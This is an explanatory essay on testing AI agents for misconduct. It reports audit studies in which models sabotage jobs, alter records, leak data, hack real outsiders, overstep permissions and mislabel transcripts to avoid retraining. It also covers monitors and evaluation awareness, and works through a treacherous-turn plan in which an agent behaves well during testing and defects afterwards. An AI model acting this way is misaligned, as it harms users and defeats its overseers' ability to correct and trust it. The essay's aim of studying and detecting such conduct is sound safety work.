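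The team should run these tests on the complete product, because the software around a model affects its behaviour. GPT-5.5 completed 28.1% of the permitted but risky-looking tasks inside the coding program Codex, and 36.6% inside OpenClaw, which encourages a model to keep using its tools until the job is done. The model's safety on the forbidden tasks hardly changed.

Matched tasks are well suited to testing written rules and norms learned from demonstrations, because both depend on the agent recognising when a rule applies. They are also a good way to check whether a mask blocks too much. But they test only the distinctions that a designer thought to write down, so they would not catch an unanticipated exploit such as marking every claim as a duplicate.

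### Let another model explore

Simulated deployments can reveal behavior that the team didn't anticipate. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, a researcher describes a situation in a short seed instruction. A language model called the auditor then simulates the people and systems that the tested model interacts with. According to Anthropic, the auditor can write messages, invent tools, make up their results, and roll the conversation back to try another approach. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, it transferred Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

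Lynch and colleagues used Petri in their summer 2026 study to look for serious misconduct in models from six companies. They wrote scenarios about jobs in which an agent's failure could do real harm, ran them, read the transcripts and revised the scenarios to look for clearer failures. The scenario with the overstated safety result had a day-by-day script that barred the auditor from suggesting leaking anything, so that the idea would have to come from the tested model. But the script also let the model see an outside audit team and a channel shared with other companies, which made leaking an obvious possibility.

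Once the researchers had a scenario that produced a failure, they ran one fixed version of it 20 times on each model. For some of the models, the table gives the number of runs in which the model secretly sabotaged a training job, altered company records to hide a suspicious payment, or sent confidential information outside the company.

| Model | Secret sabotage | Altered records | Outside disclosure |
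|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The models fail in different ways. A company that tested only for sabotage would have preferred DeepSeek V4 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though DeepSeek altered the records every time. The second column is the most relevant one for an expense assistant.

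Twenty runs per model are enough to establish that a failure recurs, but not to rank models with similar results. GPT-5.5 altered records in 13 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 8, but the 95% intervals for their true rates overlap (about 43% to 82% and 22% to 61%). Lynch and colleagues also developed the fraud scenario mostly against Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so another model may have a low rate only because they didn't find the version that would lead it to alter records.

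### Who checks the auditor?

In the summer study, GPT-5.5 classified the transcripts, including those of its own runs. Lynch and colleagues reviewed the main cases by hand and published all the transcripts, so others can check the classifications.

The fourth failure in their study is a good reason for such checks. They showed models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused, on ethical grounds, to follow an instruction, such as one to help maintain a surveillance system. The models had to label each transcript as compliant or non-compliant. In one version, the researchers warned the models that transcripts labelled non-compliant would be used to train future models not to refuse. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When the researchers instead told the models that transcripts labelled compliant would be used this way, the error rate fell to 16.7%. For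 Opus 4.8, it fell from 74.4% to 3.3%.

The transcripts were the same in both versions, so the expected consequences must have changed the labels. GPT-5.5 mislabelled only 11.1% of the transcripts in the first version. But they involved causes that Claude models tend to favor, so other companies' models may be just as biased on other subjects.

A stricter definition of "non-compliant" reduced Mythos Preview's error rate from 85.6% to 6.7%. In most of the other cases, it gave neither label, which is inconvenient for an automatic system but avoids a wrong label.

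The auditor can have the same bias. Lynch and colleagues asked Petri auditors to label the model they had just tested, after telling them that a non-compliant label would lead to the removal of the model's refusals. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs, Sonnet 4.6 in seven and GPT-5.4 in none. A team can reduce the risk by using judges from several companies, not telling them what the labels are for, and having people read a sample of transcripts that the judges passed as well as those they flagged.

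### Will the model notice the test?

In 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the job in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so these runs don't clearly show that the suspicion caused the sabotage, though the numbers are small. In an older blackmail scenario, researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being tested, and its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

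Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two remedies for evaluation awareness, which are more carefully written scenarios and a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages before the tested model sees them. Together they reduced signs of evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. But they also hid the opportunities for misconduct among more ordinary material, and some models no longer noticed these opportunities. A fall in misconduct after such a change may therefore mean only that the model didn't notice the chance to misbehave.

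Using material from real deployments also makes audits more realistic. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program gave real system prompts, tool definitions and code to the auditor. They asked a judge to pick the more realistic of two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use. The judge picked the audit 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6% without the real material. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly, so at least in that test, the lower realism of the earlier audits had not affected the result much.

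Lim and Neo go further by starting from real sessions. They took 100 public records of people working with coding agents, cut each one at a natural point and had an auditor continue it for up to three exchanges. In a similar comparison, the judge preferred these continuations to other real sessions 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for audits invented from scratch. Across 900 continuations, suspicion of being tested appeared in the tested models' output only five times, and never with certainty.

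The three models had different weaknesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro most often used a colleague's credentials when its own failed, GPT-5.6 Terra most often bypassed the protection on a file, and Kimi K3 most often made changes when the user had only asked a question. A company could apply the same approach to records of its own assistant's work if it has permission to use them.

The rate of misconduct an audit finds also depends heavily on the auditor. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports a harm score for Claude Haiku 4.5 of 13.0 with Petri as the auditor and 82.1 with a specially trained one. Giving the trained auditor tools to build realistic company applications raised the harm score only to 85.9, but it raised the measure of how far the model exceeded its instructions from 29.6 to 55.2. These scores are useful for comparing versions of an assistant under the same auditor, but not for estimating how often harm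 will occur in an office.

Simulated deployments work well for testing written rules and norms learned from demonstrations, because these can fail in ways that are hard to list. They can also expose a way around a mask, as in the blocked email example, but they are poor at revealing failures that develop slowly. For example, *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) limited its audits to 30 auditor turns, while an expense assistant might work for months.

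### Compare the agent with one already trusted

All these tests need a person or a model to judge what the agent did. When nobody can measure the true reward directly, the team may still have an older agent it trusts for comparison. Polynomaly, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues built from their traffic and epidemic experiments, tests whether software can recognise a misaligned policy by comparing it with a trusted one.

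The benchmark contains five groups of policies, 74 in total, from networks of different sizes. One of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic based on its true reward, and they left out ambiguous cases. Each group also has a trusted policy from a small or medium-sized network, whose true reward is decent but not the highest. The detector has to identify the problematic policies without seeing the true reward.

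To do this, the detector runs the unknown policy and stops at regular intervals to compare the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in the same situation. One of its measures is the Hellinger distance, which in this version is:

distance = ½ × [ (√p₁ − √q₁)² + (√p₂ − √q₂)² + … ]

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the unknown policy's probabilities for each action, and q₁, q₂ and so on are the trusted policy's. Suppose the trusted expense assistant approves a claim with probability 0.64 and refers it with probability 0.36, while the new one approves it with probability 0.36 and refers it with probability 0.64. The distance is ½ × [(0.6 − 0.8)² + (0.8 − 0.6)²] = 0.04. The distance would be 1 if the two assistants never chose the same action.

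Pan and colleagues tried three detectors. Two use the average distance over a run, calculated in different ways, and the third uses the range from the smallest distance to the largest. The table shows how often each detector scored a problematic policy higher than an acceptable one when given one of each. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Policies | Average Jensen–Shannon distance | Average Hellinger distance | Range of Hellinger distance |
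|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed in place of commute time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

No detector was reliable across all five groups. On the epidemic policies, the two averages performed about as well as guessing, while the range did well, probably because the policies differed sharply on only a few important days. If two policies disagree completely on 4 days out of 200 and agree on the rest, the average distance is 0.02, but the range is 1.

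The samples are also very small. The first group has seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which makes 21 comparisons, so changing the result of one comparison moves the score by almost five percentage points. A team with a new agent also wouldn't know in advance which detector to rely on.

This comparison suits reward shaping, where the old and new agents can take the same actions and differ in training or network size. The team could also compare an agent with the experts whose demonstrations it learned from. For a masked agent, the team should compare the probabilities before the mask is applied, because the mask would hide the difference between the agents.

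Comparing an agent with a trusted policy reveals little when the agent has new tools. The trusted three-button assistant never sends email, so every email from its successor counts as a complete disagreement, whether it is a polite reminder or a fraud. A detector also can't distinguish a better policy from a worse one if both are equally unlike the trusted policy.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that a language model can learn a small trick, such as a flattering tone, that earns more reward while barely changing the overall distribution of its outputs. The survey recommends examining the model's internal activity as well as its outputs. An agent might also learn to evade a detector if its training penalises whatever the detector flags, so Pan and colleagues say that detectors have to withstand deliberate attempts to fool them.

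No analysis of the training record alone can reliably show whether an automatic checker has accepted wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) considers a monitor with access only to that record: the prompts, the answers, the checker's rewards and the changes to the model. Suppose the checker accepts a certain set of answers. Training depends only on the checker's verdicts, so it would run the same way and leave the same record whether all those answers were correct or some were wrong. The monitor must therefore raise the alarm in both cases or in neither, and it is wrong in one of them.

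Overcoming this limit requires information from outside the record. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) describes a detector that compares the proxy reward with performance on the true objective, which requires some way to measure that objective. For the expense assistant, somebody has to check a sample of closed claims with the employees and the bank to confirm that the right people received the right amounts.

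## How much does a passed test prove?

Suppose the expense assistant settles 3,000 test claims without making a wrong payment. Even with a clean record that long, it could still fail many times at work, so the company can't conclude that it will do as well there.

Let p be the true rate of wrong payments. If the claims are independent of one another, the chance of getting n of them right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the highest rate that fits a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

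(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 clean claims, the limit is 0.1%. If the supplier sells the assistant to companies that together file a million claims a day, that limit equals 1,000 wrong payments a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the supplier would need about 3 million clean claims to lower the limit to one a day.

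The rule applies only to independent trials. When Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether models would attack outsiders during simulated hacking exercises, Claude Opus 5.5 never did so in 300 runs, three for each of 100 scenarios. The limit would be 1% if all 300 runs were independent, but if the model tends to act the same way each time it is given the same scenario, the number of independent trials is closer to 100 and the limit closer to 3%.

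### Drawing from a different barrel

The rule also assumes that the assistant's later work resembles the test. In Arbital's analogy, a large sample from Barrel A supports a statistical guarantee about further draws from Barrel A, but not about draws from Barrel B.

When a system is used more generally, the mix of inputs it receives can change even if the model stays the same. Suppose the assistant gets half of all foreign-currency claims wrong, and these make up 1 in 10,000 of the claims from which the test is drawn. The assistant has an 86% chance of passing a test of 3,000 claims without an error. If the company then opens an office abroad and the share of foreign-currency claims rises to 1 in 100, the failure rate becomes 0.5%, five times the 0.1% limit that the test seemed to establish.

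New tools can let an AI system fail in ways its earlier record couldn't have revealed. An assistant with only three buttons can't wrongly mark claims as duplicates in the database, so the 3,000 claims it handled without error didn't test for that failure.

Arbital accepts that tests can still be informative, because one barrel can be a good guide to another. Strictly speaking, measurements of the electron's mass before and after 1 January 2017 also come from two barrels, but nobody expects them to differ. Someone who distrusts a test needs a reason to think the change matters. Giving the assistant database access is a good reason, because it changes which option scores highest, but changing the font on its screen is not.

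*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reported no confirmed sabotage by any of four models. Three months later, UK AISI caught Claude Mythos 5 acting against real people during a hacking exercise. The two results are compatible because they come from different models doing different kinds of work.

Anthropic had tested Mythos 5 before releasing it, but never with a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about what was real and had no permitted solution. It had also trained two versions of the model, only one of which practised on tasks that rewarded it for accepting that it couldn't succeed. The version without those tasks scored slightly worse on tests of conduct, though within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now thinks dropping the practice tasks was a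 mistake.

### The safety-test objection

The legal scholar John Danaher has described an objection to predictions of AI catastrophe that he considers forceful. The objection is that developers could rigorously test an AI in a constrained environment before releasing it, and so should be able to ensure that it poses no existential risk. A similar argument is that careful engineers would discard every weak AI that misbehaved, so only well-behaved ones would ever become strong.

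Arbital lists several ways this could go wrong. The project that moves fastest may not be careful. If no system meets the original standard, somebody may eventually lower it. The constrained environment may also leak, as happened in 2026 when configuration errors connected models under test to the internet.

Yudkowsky's main reply is that an AI able to model its testers can show them what they hope to see. In Arbital's story, an AI that maximises smiles discovers that it can produce them by tickling people, and its programmers change its goal to rule this out. Later it realises that heroin would work even better, but it remembers the earlier change and predicts another. So it gives nobody heroin and behaves as reassuringly as it can until the programmers can no longer stop it.

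Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* compares this kind of reply to sceptical theism, a position in the philosophy of religion. Sceptical theists hold that people know far too little, compared with God, to infer that an evil is pointless because it seems so. In an article for IEET, a technology think tank, Danaher notes that critics think this position severely undermines what people can claim to know, and argues that the case for AI catastrophe has a similar effect. Anyone who applied Yudkowsky's reply without limit could never count good behaviour as evidence in any AI's favour.

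Each side is partly right. Suppose that before testing, the designers think there is a 70% chance that their assistant is sound, a 20% chance that it has a flaw that tests would expose, and a 10% chance that it has a flaw and hides it during tests. A long clean record all but eliminates the second possibility. The other two remain in the ratio of 7 to 1, so the chance of a flaw falls from 30% to 12.5%. Danaher is therefore right that testing is informative, but another million clean runs of the same kind would not lower the 12.5%.

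The dispute is therefore partly about how likely concealment was to begin with. An assistant that sees only claims and buttons has no information about its testers, so concealment is close to impossible. Concealment is much more plausible for a language model that has read about AI testing and can open its designers' email.

### An agent that waits

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this change from cooperation to open pursuit of a different goal a treacherous turn. In the notation used earlier for a wider choice of actions, V is how good the outcome is by human values, and π₁ is the policy the AI chooses during testing. The programmers expect a good outcome from π₁, but the AI already expects a bad one:

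E_Q,t[ V | π₁ ] > 0

E_P,t[ V | π₁ ] < 0

Arbital adds that the AI expects its behavior to look good while the programmers can still intervene, and expects the harm to come afterwards.

Suppose an expense assistant's goal is to close as many claims as possible over 100 days, and the first 30 are a test. It can close 40 claims a day by working honestly or 500 a day by marking every claim a duplicate. If it marks duplicates on the first day, the designers take away its database access and it closes 40 a day after that, for a total of 4,460. If it works honestly during the test and starts marking duplicates on day 31, when nobody is checking, it closes 36,200. The assistant could choose the second plan without disliking its designers. It needs only a goal that extends beyond the test and a good guess about when they will stop checking.

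An upgrade can also go wrong without any deception. When the assistant had only three buttons, it hid nothing, because honest work was its best option. It started marking duplicates only when it got the database. If its designers had tested it with the database, they would have seen the problem at once. The same test might not reveal a treacherous assistant, because such an assistant would look for signs that the database was fake and behave well if it found any.

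### Told that nothing was real

The 2026 incidents are evidence of how models act when they misjudge, or say they misjudge, whether their surroundings are real. They were not treacherous turns. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercises or tried to evade oversight.

Anthropic's September assessment covers the seven misconfigured test runs, which involved four models and lasted about 10 to 34 hours each. The testers had told every model that it had no internet access. In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. By September, it regretted relying so heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

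Mythos 5's statements about its surroundings did not reliably show what it could recognise. Separate copies of the model that saw each result in isolation judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, but during the run the model clearly treated new evidence as real after only 1% of its actions.

In replays that started just before the model committed to its plan, it called the target real about 11% of the time. Adding evidence that the target was real raised this to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Reminding the model which systems it was allowed to touch worked better, but the effect faded. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action and in only 40% when it came three turns earlier, a decline that a short test could easily miss.

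An unreleased research model in the same assessment seemed more careful. It spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and broke into an outside system, but stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. In replays from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so it probably stopped by luck in the original run, which nobody could have known from that run alone.

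The UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in its own tests. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, to find out what they can do. When the institute disclosed the incident in August, its researchers did not yet know at what point the model had understood that it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

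Järviniemi and colleagues used their replays of the incident to test how much evidence would stop Mythos 5. A model on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. They inserted up to 16 clarifications into Mythos 5's summary, for example that its target was a real person unconnected with the exercise. About four were usually enough for it to say, when asked, that an attack would do harm. With all 16, it still continued the attack in each of 25 replays. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

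### Fewer attacks and more suspicion

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 new simulated exercises to see how often they would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The last column shows the main reason that appeared in each model's reasoning when it did not go through with an attack.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
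| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

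Two models have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5's is much less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. If GPT-5.5 held back mainly because an attack looked difficult, it might attack when given better tools or an easier target. By the rule of three, 500 runs without an attack put the 95% upper limit on the attack rate at 0.6%, but that limit applies only to exercises with the same obstacles.

The Claude models newer than Mythos 5 did far better, but they also suspected much more often that the exercise was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, though it identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better values.

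Excluding the suspicious runs would help only a little. If a model voiced suspicion in 180 of 300 clean runs, the other 120 would give a limit of 2.5% instead of 1%. Even then, the model might have been suspicious in some of the 120 without writing it down.

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish this suspicion from a belief that the surroundings are simulated, which can have the opposite effect. A model that thinks it is being graded has a reason to behave well, so the test may understate how often it would misbehave in real use. But if it thinks its target is fake, it may see no harm in attacking, and the test may overstate the danger. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its 32% result may therefore be weak evidence of what it would do to a real target.

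Testers can't simply discount such runs, though, because models also call real surroundings fake. OpenAI found this kind of reasoning in 0.76% of its internal traffic, according to Järviniemi and colleagues. Anthropic suggests that its models may assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because much of their training takes place in simulations. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest conduct on the grounds that it was in a simulation. It was right about that each time, but the habit is dangerous in a model that can't reliably tell simulations from real surroundings.

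The rates also depend on who runs the test. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time in Anthropic's own simulations, but attempted delivery only 1% and 0.3% of the time, respectively, in the institute's test. Anthropic counted a wider range of actions, including faking an identity, and its auditor tried to provoke misconduct. Mythos 5 did by far the worst of the three in both tests, so that comparison is fairly secure, but neither test is a sound basis for predicting how often any of them would misbehave in an office.

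UK AISI considers it scientifically much harder to test how a model will behave than to test what it can do. A model shows it can do a task by completing it, but it may pass up one chance to misbehave and still take the next.

### Widening access in stages

The supplier can get better evidence by letting the assistant do real work on a small scale. It might start with 1% of its customers, who file 10,000 claims a day, and have auditors check 100 of those claims each day. If the assistant gets 0.1% of claims wrong, the auditors have a 95% chance of finding at least one error within 30 days. By then the company would have made about 300 wrong payments, compared with 30,000 under a full launch.

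In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology argues that control should rest mainly on staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation, though it still considers tests before deployment necessary. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour review before letting it work widely as an agent inside the company, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use.

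An advantage of staging is that the early claims are real, so the assistant would be wrong to dismiss them as a test. However, each stage tests only the tools and customers it includes. If the second stage adds a payment system, the first month's record can't rule out misuse of it. An assistant that expects more access next month also has the same reason to wait as it had during testing. And staging is a poor way to discover irreversible harms, such as a leak of the payroll file.

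### Watching the agent at work

Monitoring can catch what tests miss, but only if someone checks the right data. The UK institute discovered its incident because its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. That is reassuring about past use, but it doesn't justify using the rule of three to put the failure rate below 3 in 481 million, because few of those models had the same opportunity and the scan may have missed something.

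The Anthropic monitor misled by Mythos 5's reasoning reviews transcripts after the event. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. With the research model, the reasoning helped the monitor. The monitor caught that incident only because the model noticed the harm and described it in its reasoning, and the monitor flagged nothing in the record of the model's actions. Companies would do better to run monitors both with and without the reasoning than to choose one.

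Other monitors check each action before it takes effect. The one in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because the research model's actions looked like ordinary steps in a permitted exercise. Anthropic has newer blocking monitors designed to detect models leaving their test environments, and it reports that they do so reliably, but they haven't yet been used on a model that is trying to get past them.

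### Looking inside the model

Inspecting a model's internal activity could help detect concealment, because an agent that behaves perfectly may still represent internally that it is being tested. Anthropic tried two tools on the Mythos 5 run. One translates internal activity into sentences, and the other measures how closely that activity resembles what usually comes before a particular word.

Both tools gave hints of unspoken doubt. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated at 234 of its actions, and at 44 of these the first tool indicated that they were real. The second tool found signs of words such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the surroundings simulated, and at 8.2% in similar text. These differences are small, and the translating tool sometimes invents things. Anthropic treats the results as weak evidence that the model's statements did not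 fully match its internal state. Arbital also warns that an AI might try to hide its internal workings from its programmers.

Even an unreliable internal check could provide evidence that more test runs can't. In the earlier example, a long clean record left a 12.5% chance that the assistant was hiding a flaw. Suppose a check flags half of all assistants that hide a flaw and a tenth of sound ones. If it doesn't flag this assistant, the chance of a hidden flaw falls to about 7%. To calculate this for a real assistant, the designers would need to know how often the check misses deliberate concealment, and Anthropic's results don't include that figure.
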